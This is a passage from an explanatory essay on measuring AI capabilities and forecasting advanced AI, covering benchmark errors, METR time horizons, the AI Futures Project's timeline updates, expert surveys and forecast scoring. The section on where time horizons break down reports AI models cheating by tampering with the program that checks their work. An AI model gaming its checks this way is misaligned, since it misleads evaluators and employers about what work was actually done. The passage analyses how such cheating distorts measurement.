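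No statistical method can fully make up for faulty benchmarks. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems instead of 50. If an answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem gets no credit. If 10% of the keys on a benchmark were wrong, even a perfect model would score only about 90%, but in the ECI formula scores can get arbitrarily close to 100%. With a slope of 0.1, every sufficiently strong model would therefore appear to be 22 points above that benchmark's difficulty, however much better it became. Other errors can push scores up, such as bad wording that makes a problem easier than intended.

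Scores from before and after the correction are therefore not comparable. For example, the 17 problems that Epoch counted as solved in its impact report for 2025 are from the old version. FrontierMath was one of Epoch's best-known products, so Epoch had more reason than most to get it right, but it still had to fix more than two-fifths of the benchmark. Benchmarks that nobody has rechecked probably contain many errors too.

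### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR begins by timing people with the relevant skills. Kwa and colleagues combined the times from successful attempts at each task using the geometric mean, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. For some tasks METR had no usable timings, so it estimated the length.

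Timing only successful attempts can make hard tasks look short. Suppose five skilled people try a task. Two finish in three hours, and the other three give up after eight hours. METR would count this as a three-hour task, although most of the group couldn't do it in a working day.

METR then has an AI model attempt each task several times and records whether it succeeds. Models generally succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to the results:

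chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (log₂ horizon − log₂ task length)))

This is the ECI formula with the logarithm of human working time in place of the benchmark's difficulty. Because of the logarithm, going from a one-hour task to a two-hour task is the same size step as going from a one-minute task to a two-minute task. The horizon in the formula is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

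Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6 for each doubling of task length. Its chances of success would be:

| Task length | 48 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 80% | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing this by the slope gives 2.3, so the 80% horizon is four hours halved 2.3 times, or about 48 minutes.

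A "four-hour model" therefore still fails nearly a quarter of one-hour tasks. If the curve held at very high success rates, the model would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person just over a minute. A second model with the same 50% horizon but a slope of 1.2 would have an 80% horizon of about an hour and 48 minutes. It would be far more useful to anyone who needs reliable work, but a chart of 50% horizons would show no difference between the two.

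The time horizon is easier to understand than the ECI but draws on a narrower set of tests. A reader commenting on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* preferred the ECI as a measure of general capability because it uses more data and a wider variety of it. The reader seems right that a longer time horizon shows that a model succeeds more consistently at longer coding tasks, while a higher ECI requires progress on several benchmarks on which other models do poorly.

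### Where the time horizon breaks down

METR has few tasks that take people longer than 16 hours, and it regards horizons above that length as unreliable. To see why, suppose it had only five such tasks, all 32 hours long, and gave a model one attempt at each. With a slope of 0.6, two successes would imply a horizon of about 20 hours and three would imply about 51 hours, so a single lucky run would more than double the result. METR's actual fit also uses shorter tasks, but once a model completes nearly all of those, they provide little evidence of how much further its abilities extend.

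More long tasks would help, but they are expensive to create and time. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* discusses MirrorCode, a benchmark of long coding tasks that Epoch and METR developed together.

Cheating is harder to deal with. A model can sometimes pass without doing the task, for example by tampering with the program that checks its work. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and got three incompatible time horizons, depending on how it scored the cheating.

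An invented case shows how far apart such values can be. A model makes 20 attempts at eight-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in six, fails honestly in eight and cheats in six. With a slope of 0.6, the results would be:

| Treatment of the six cheating attempts | Success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 30% | about 3 hours |
| Leave them out | 43% | about 6 hours |
| Count them as successes | 60% | about 13 hours |

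An employer who wants the work done should count cheating as failure. That may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to finish some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving out the attempts where it cheated can make the time horizon too long, because a model may cheat mostly on the tasks it finds hardest, which would leave a set that is too easy. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model can get past the checker by any means, which is a poor measure of its skill at the work. If a model cheats often, its time horizon depends heavily on how the evaluator chose to score cheating, so a reader needs to know which method was used.

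### How top-scoring models do at Epoch's own work

Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, began the group's test of AI on its staff's real work by trying to get AI agents to do his job. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, he proposed choosing tasks that people do regularly, testing how well AI does them, and retesting as models improve. The agents failed all of his tasks, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

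Epoch later expanded this into the Epoch Automation Reports, whose 11 tasks fall into five categories of work. The models have to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch grades their output against a list of requirements, and a score of 100% means Epoch would be content to hand the task over to AI.

The best two models met 65% of the requirements in October 2026. Hong and colleagues considered this a failure because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The models were better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer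 given the same task made a clean, simple one.

Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short of the employee standard in November, when they had the two highest ECI scores.

A model can improve a great deal on individual requirements without getting much closer to this standard. If a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all 20 only 12% of the time. At 98%, it meets all 20 about 67% of the time. So the share of work that an employer can accept without changes may stay low for years and then rise quickly. Epoch has seen this happen with simple charts, which it now partly automates.

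Most benchmarks in the ECI score each question separately, and the questions usually contain everything the model needs to answer them. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, found a similar limit in three benchmarks designed to resemble paid digital work. They expected progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but the tasks were well defined and relatively self-contained, so even high scores would not mean that AI could do a whole job.

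The two models that led the October test, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, also had the top two ECI scores in Lee's comparison. With so few models and tasks, this is only weak evidence that a higher ECI goes with better work, but the failures on Epoch's own tasks do not show that the ECI ranks models wrongly. Epoch's method of building the index does not identify a score at which a model becomes good enough to work unsupervised. An employer who wants to know whether a model that scores 174 can take over a task will have to try it on that task and check the results as carefully as Epoch did.

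## How do measurements become forecasts?

A time horizon or an ECI score describes a model that already exists. To estimate when advanced AI will arrive, forecasters extend a trend, build a mathematical model of what drives it, or ask people for their judgment. In 2026, these methods gave central dates more than 20 years apart.

### Extending a trend

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when some model will complete month-long tasks half the time. A working month is about 167 hours, or 13.9 times as long, so the horizon has to double 3.8 times. Multiplying 3.8 by the doubling time gives the date:

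| Results behind the trend | Doubling time | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| METR's, since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 |
| 2024 and 2025 only | 122 days | May 2027 |
| METR's, since 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 |

All three dates start from the same model and measurement, but they differ by up to 13 months because they use different past results. The gap grows as the forecasts look further ahead. For tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours, the fastest trend gives November 2027 and the slowest gives January 2030.

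METR published the 89-day and 196-day figures in January 2026. The 122-day figure is the four-month doubling time in *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post that also gives three months for 2025 alone. The top two rows of the table cover roughly the same years, so even people who agree on the period can get different doubling times.

Statistical evidence favors a recent, faster trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted held-back results. Three of the four measures, including the ECI and the time horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch thinks the cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Another LessWrong post, *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations so here*, found that a line with a change of slope fits METR's results better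 than a single straight line.

Forecasters can fit a trend closely to past data without knowing whether the cause of the acceleration will last. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo suggested that progress had sped up because companies began scaling up reinforcement learning in 2024. He expected growth to fall back towards its long-run average because companies couldn't keep scaling reinforcement learning at that pace once it made up most of training. New models then stayed on the fast trend, and by April 2026 he had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four.

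The forecast date also depends on the success rate required. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos in May 2026. Reaching 167 hours would require almost 5.8 more doublings. If each takes 122 days, a model would first do month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about April 2028, nearly a year after the date for 50%.

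All these dates are for tasks like the ones METR uses. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that when METR projected its trend five years ahead in 2025, it added the condition "if these results generalize to real-world software tasks".

### How the AI Futures Model works

Extending a trend line assumes that the causes of past progress will keep driving it at the same rate. The AI Futures Project tries to model those causes instead. The main quantity in its model is effective compute, which combines training compute with improvements in software. If a company trains an AI model with ten times as many operations, and better software lets it reach a given level of ability with a third of the operations, its effective compute has grown 30-fold.

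The model is a loop:

1. Researchers, AI models and computing power for experiments together produce better software.
2. Better software and larger training runs increase effective compute, which makes the next AI models more capable.
3. More capable models take over more of the coding, so the company can run experiments sooner.
4. They also improve at what the team calls research taste, which means choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Each experiment then yields more progress, and the loop speeds up.

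The first milestone is the automated coder, which arrives when the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI's research taste then has to catch up before the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) arrives. At that point, the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The team also forecasts a broader milestone, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

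The team runs the model many times with different values for its inputs, which produces a range of dates. Only some of the values come from data, and the team calls the rest intuitive guesses. Each forecaster then adjusts the result for whatever the model leaves out. In December 2025, for example, Lifland moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data.

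Changes to the model's structure can move the dates more than new evidence does. The December 2025 version put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. The older model assumed in effect that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would permanently improve twice as fast, but in practice the easy improvements run out. Correcting this and lowering the estimated speed-up from early AI models added about two years, part of which came from fixing a bug.

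The shape of the time horizon trend matters just as much. Kokotajlo preferred a superexponential trend, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months. With a constant doubling time of four months, it would have grown about a thousandfold by then. The argument for the superexponential trend is that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the horizon must become infinite. But nobody knows how sharply the curve should bend. When Kokotajlo switched to a constant doubling time and kept his other inputs the same, his date for the automated coder moved from 2029 to 2034. With a shorter constant doubling time of about four months, the date was 2030.

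### From time horizons to coding speed

In April 2026 the team was still using time horizons to estimate when the automated coder would arrive. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave earlier dates than before because METR's revised task set showed a faster trend and newly tested models had kept up with it. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That judgment alone removes about 1.6 doublings, which makes the date more than six months earlier on a simple extrapolation with four-month doublings.

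By August the team thought this method had "huge weaknesses". Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed strongly about how superexponential the trend was, which could lead to vastly different predictions. The team kept the time horizon as one of three ways to set the date, but gave the most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it.

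The simple version of the uplift method assumes that the extra speed from AI, which is the uplift minus one, keeps doubling at a constant rate:

months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that engineers at AI companies were working at twice their unaided speed, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to working at 20 times the unaided speed. On these estimates, the extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

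The formula is easy to follow, but nobody has a good measurement of the uplift. The evidence that Kokotajlo considered ranged from 1.04 to 4. With his other two values unchanged, the dates span more than two and a half years:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Source | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's experiment | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's survey of its employees | September 2027 |

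The low figure is probably too low. METR (2026) had developers do some tasks with AI and others without it, and some developers were reluctant to include tasks they would hate to do without AI, so the experiment missed some of the work AI helps with most. The high figure is probably too high, since the AI Futures team expects Anthropic's staff to overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

The doubling time is uncertain too. In the same Anthropic surveys, the reported speedup rose from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months, which implies that the extra speed doubled about every two months. The team lengthened this to 3.5 months because the newest model was unusually strong for its date, and Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly in deference to other researchers. Respondents to a separate METR (2026) survey estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March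 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. These answers imply that the extra value doubled in about seven months over the past year but would take about 20 months to double again. Value is not the same as speed, and METR had tentative reasons to doubt the size of the answers. Still, these respondents expected growth to slow sharply, whereas Kokotajlo's simple formula includes no such slowdown.

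The team also added a revenue-based method. The leading AI company's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI, so the team extended that relationship and guessed how much a company would be earning when it got its first automated coder. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it also depends on factors such as how much computing power the company sets aside for customers.

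Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him basically the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than three separate measurements would be, because he chose the inputs to all three methods. The team also acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

The August post also cleared up what the dates mean. The authors had not agreed on whether to allow for a slowdown, for example if a government intervened. They decided that from then on their forecasts would assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

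### The update of 10 November 2026

In November the team moved its dates again because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to its own AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold. This is a bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive, since progress also depends on computing power for experiments. In August even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

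| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous forecast | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Faster time horizon trend |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Uplift and revenue methods |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 | METR's estimate for Anthropic |

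Halstead's August median for the automated coder was January 2029. The table's last row is for a harder milestone than the other rows, so the shift in November was larger than it looks. In August, Kokotajlo gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median for SAR was about 2030, according to a post quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

The team estimated the date of SAR in several ways:

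| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in self-reported labour uplift | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much uplift each ECI point adds | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
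| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The labour uplift method gives the latest date partly because it doesn't account for AI speeding up its own development. That date may still be too early if people overstate how much AI helps them. Davidson's model applies only if better software can set off runaway progress without more computing power.

The earliest date comes from the AI Futures Model. The team kept only the existing simulations that had a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. In these runs, AI usually had better research taste already, so SAR followed within months. When the team also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the dates got later, because the speed-up grew more slowly between May and November than in most of the runs that passed the first filter.

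Filtering selects the most suitable inputs but assumes that the model's structure is right. The model had not predicted the speed-up, and the team could not reach strong conclusions about why. If the structure was at fault, that flaw also affects the filtered dates. Several of the methods also rely on data or estimates from Anthropic, so their evidence overlaps. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

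### Asking experts

The Forecasting Research Institute and AI Impacts collect judgments from people who mostly haven't built a model. *Introducing LEAP* describes the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project whose members include AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. The project also surveys superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) and members of the public. Participants answer new questions every month and explain their reasoning.

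Because the panel keeps many of the same members, the institute can see whether individuals change their minds, which is hard to do with a survey that recruits new people each time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* points out that a group's forecast can change solely because different people are answering.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked the panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance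 by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

So 2050 is a conditional date. Multiplying each figure by 80% gives overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the panel reaches an even chance of AGI only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person.

The institute can settle questions that have no official answer by asking whether panellists will agree that something has happened, but the results are easy to misread. A forecaster who expects 20% of the panel to call progress "rapid" has not given rapid progress a 20% chance. She may be almost certain that it won't happen and still expect a minority to disagree. The institute had to correct its first report after readers found this kind of error.

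A median also hides a lot of uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that only about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the rest comes from each expert's own uncertainty.

AI Impacts surveys a larger group less often. For its latest survey, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026, it emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 responses remained after it removed people invited by mistake, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

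That could make the dates later. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies.

AI Impacts asks researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The year by which researchers gave this a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest survey. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) says that almost all its questions were identical to those in the earlier surveys, so new wording is unlikely to explain the change from 2059 to 2047.

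Within a single survey, however, wording can shift the forecast by decades. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the forecast date for the automation of every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. This is odd because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains the gap in the previous survey by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment. But respondents estimated when occupations would become *automatable*, which doesn't require anyone to automate them. AI Impacts says the reason for the gap is unclear. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) shows that the gap already existed in the 2016 survey, which put full automation 122 years away.

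The form of the answer can also change the result. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey, asked some people how likely such machines were within a given number of years and others how many years it would take to reach a given probability. A person with settled beliefs should give consistent answers to both. This choice had a large effect in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and the AI Futures Project cites that effect as a reason to doubt that most experts have thought much about AGI dates.

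Finally, surveyors can combine the answers in different ways. In 2016 AI Impacts averaged people's probabilities and took the year when the average reached 50%. Suppose three researchers put the chance of some milestone by 2042 at 90%, 45% and 15%. The average is 50%, so the group's date is 2042, although two of the three think the milestone will probably come later. Taking the median of the years when each researcher's own probability reaches 50% would give a date after 2042.

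### Why one group gives 2050 and another 2027

The headline dates answer different questions:

| | Forecasting Research Institute | AI Impacts | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central date | 2050 | 2042 | 2027 |
| Milestone | AGI, for non-physical work | Machines better and cheaper at every task | SAR |
| Condition | AGI comes before 2100 | Science continues undisrupted | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
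| Date of answers | April and May 2026 | December 2024 | November 2026 |

A company could have an AI that does all its research long before anyone sells one that outperforms top lawyers and accountants at a reasonable price. TED-AI is a fairer comparison with the panel's AGI, and the AI Futures authors give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The panel's figures imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so most of the gap between the two forecasts remains.

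The assumption of no slowdown doesn't close the gap either. If a forecaster gives TED-AI a 50% chance before 2028 without a slowdown, and gives a 30% chance to a slowdown that would rule it out, her overall chance is still 35%. The panel answered six months before the November update, but the AI Futures authors moved their own dates by a few years at most in that time, and a similar shift would leave the panel's forecast in the 2040s.

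Both sides can use the same measure on one question. The institute asked when a model would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability on METR's test, and the median expert said 2030. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, so the horizon had to double 2.4 times. Even at METR's slow long-run rate of 196 days per doubling, this would take until August 2027. The experts' answer implies that each doubling will take a year and a half or more. Superforecasters said 2028, which is much closer to the trend. This is a real disagreement about whether recent progress will continue. The AI Futures Project has the better argument here, because anyone who expects a trend to slow that much should be able to name a cause.

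The other real disagreement is about feedback loops, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Small differences in the strength of the loop have large effects on forecasts. Suppose the first doubling of research speed takes a year. In the model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 70% as long as the one before, so the first five doublings would take 2.8 years and the next five less than six months. In the median case of the December 2025 model, each doubling took 20% longer than the last if only research taste improved, so the first five would take over seven years and the next five more than 18. Growth in computing power would shorten these times.

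Forecasters outside the AI Futures Project have generally given less weight to a strong loop. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports a pilot survey that asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters about a threefold acceleration, enough to fit the progress of 2018 to 2024 into two years. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the experts gave it a median chance of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. The sample is tiny, and the answers came more than a year before METR estimated a twofold speed-up at Anthropic. That estimate is the best evidence that the loop has already started, but Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

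People who expect later dates can argue that real work differs greatly from benchmarks. AI researchers, for example, have ambiguous goals and can take a long time to find out whether a new idea has improved a model. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply. Naam found that between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed with 80% success grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend would suggest. If progress is that slow in software, where AI is strongest, it is reasonable to expect that AI will take a long time to outperform top professionals in every office job.

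Naam used little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic hadn't published anything as detailed. The AI Futures Project relied mainly on METR's estimate for Anthropic, which covers tasks that are easy to measure. Both could be right about what they looked at if Anthropic is ahead of its rivals or AI is improving faster on tests than at messy work.

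## How accurate have the forecasts been?

The forecast dates of 2027, 2042 and 2050 are still in the future, so nobody can judge their accuracy yet. But the same groups have also forecast benchmark scores, company revenue and how much AI speeds up research, and the dates for some of those forecasts have passed.

### How to score a forecast

Forecasters often use the Brier score. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

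Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Lower Brier scores are better. If a forecaster gives an event a 14% chance and it happens, she scores (0.14 − 1)² = 0.74. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, and one of 90% would have scored 0.01. Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. It also means a forecaster does best on average by stating the probability she really believes.

A single question is weak evidence of who forecasts better. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%. Ana says 70%, and Ben, who knows nothing about the subject, says 50%. Ana scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while Ben scores 0.25 either way. So Ben beats Ana 30% of the time, although her forecast is exactly right. Ana beats Ben about 65% of the time over ten separate questions like this one, and about 98% of the time over a hundred.

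Those figures assume that the questions are unrelated, and questions about AI rarely are. A panel that underestimates how fast language models will improve will make forecasts that are too low for mathematics, coding and reading tests. If the errors on n questions have an average correlation of r, they carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) unrelated questions. With a correlation of 0.5, 40 questions are equivalent to about two unrelated ones. Adding more people to the panel doesn't help much if they all read the same news.

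A score should also be compared with a baseline, and for AI benchmarks the obvious one is the trend line, which anyone can extend.

### Experts and superforecasters expected too little

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on threats to humanity ran from June to October 2022 and ended about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute analysed the answers of 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, who first made forecasts alone and then worked in teams and tried to persuade each other. Some of the questions were short-term enough for the institute to score three years later. For four questions about AI, it calculated how likely each group had thought it that AI would do at least as well as it did:

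| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A well-calibrated group would average about 50% over many such questions, because results would exceed its expectations about as often as they fell short. Both groups' forecasts were too low on all four questions. On the Olympiad question, the Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

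The experts did better on AI, but all four AI questions depended on the progress of language models, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than four. The institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups across all the questions it could score, which also covered other subjects. The people with the best short-term forecasts did not hold distinctive views about the long-run dangers either. The tournament therefore gives little help in deciding whose view of those dangers to believe.

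The institute's current panel seems to have made the same mistake as the 2022 forecasters, without the excuse that ChatGPT had not yet been released. In its survey of April and May 2026, the median expert expected the best 80% time horizon at the end of the year to be about 3.4 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and by May the preview of Claude Mythos had raised it to 3 hours and 6 minutes. Measured in doublings, that was almost nine-tenths of the growth the panel expected by December.

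The trend line would have done better. Extending METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days from the day the survey opened gives 3.7 hours at the end of December, and a doubling time of 122 days gives 6.4 hours. The panel's median was below both. The question is still open, and an outcome above the median would not in itself be a failure. But a record can't fall, so the outcome will be below 3.4 hours only if no model beats Mythos by more than 18 minutes in over seven months.

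### How the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*

Unlike a panel's separate numerical forecasts, a scenario such as *AI 2027* describes a whole sequence of events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) graded it by estimating the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario. A pace of 1 means progress matched the scenario, and 0.5 means it was half as fast.

Suppose the scenario predicted that a benchmark score would rise steadily from 40 to 60 over eight months, and it actually rose to 53. The score gained 13 of the 20 predicted points, so the pace of real progress was 65%. When a quantity grows exponentially, the predicted figure can be very wrong even if the pace is respectable. If the scenario predicted six doublings and only four happened, the pace would be 67%, but the real figure would be a quarter of the predicted one.

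The authors estimated that overall progress in 2025 was roughly 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. In July 2026 they added that newer data pointed to about 75%. They also judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on pace.

The result depends heavily on the averaging method. Giving each category of prediction equal weight put progress at between 58% and 66% of the predicted pace. Giving each individual prediction equal weight produced a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. For example, if progress was at 90% of the predicted pace on six benchmarks, but at 40% on one measure of revenue and one of coding speed, the average over the eight predictions would be 78%, while the average over the three categories would be 57%.

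This choice greatly affects the projected dates. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, this transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By the same arithmetic, it would end in late 2029 at 58% and mid-2028 at 84%. Before allowing for AI's help with research, they expected later dates than the 65% pace implies, because they thought growth in training compute and staff would slow.

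People who grade their own work can choose the data, decide which predictions count and interpret vague ones generously. For example, the scenario said that companies would update their models "frequently", which could mean every day or every few months. In this case the authors seem to have been fairly strict. They preferred the averages that made the scenario look less accurate, and published the others too. They also acknowledged that the scenario had overstated the leading company's lead over its rivals, which it put at three to nine months and they judged to be two months at most. An independent grader could still have weighted the categories differently.

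The 65% is a poor measure of how good the team's probabilities were, because the team expected progress in 2025 to be slower than in the scenario. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of the scenario's co-authors, said at the time of release that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028 and that other team members had later medians. It suggested thinking of the scenario as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", which would mean the team saw about an 80% chance that events would move more slowly. To test their probabilities, the team would have to score them directly.

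### The speed-up that its model did not expect

The AI Futures Model produces probabilities, and in November 2026 one of them looked very bad. In August the team had written in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that better modelling and evidence made it feel "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, it inferred the 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's report. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given that less than a 4% chance. A 4% forecast for something that happens has a Brier score of 0.92.

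A single miss like this could be bad luck, since about one in 25 of the events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 4% will happen. But it is also evidence for any rival model that gave the event a higher probability. Someone who was 80% confident in the model's structure, and 20% confident in an alternative that gave the speed-up a 30% chance, should now be about 35% confident in the model. The model's weight is now 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032 and the alternative's is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the model has about 35% of the total.

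This assumes that the speed-up happened, and METR's estimate of it is uncertain. METR put recent progress at Anthropic at about 1.9 times the earlier rate and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, which gives the AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If the true figure were 1.3, the same calculation would give an AI-driven speed-up of only 1.24, and the August forecast would look much better.

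Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders can't do much to narrow that range. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better concrete evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as necessary to avoid giving competitors a roadmap. But in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

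If METR is right, either the model's inputs or its structure was wrong. The AI Futures team examined both possibilities in an analysis it called highly preliminary. One of its leading candidate explanations is that coding by AI close to the automated coder speeds up research much more than the model allows. The loop would then start before any company could do without its human engineers.

The AI Futures Project said that its December 2025 model gave later dates than the model behind *AI 2027* in significant part because it projected smaller speed-ups before the full automation of coding. The team may therefore have overcorrected its estimate of these early speed-ups, which was the part of the model that mattered in 2026.

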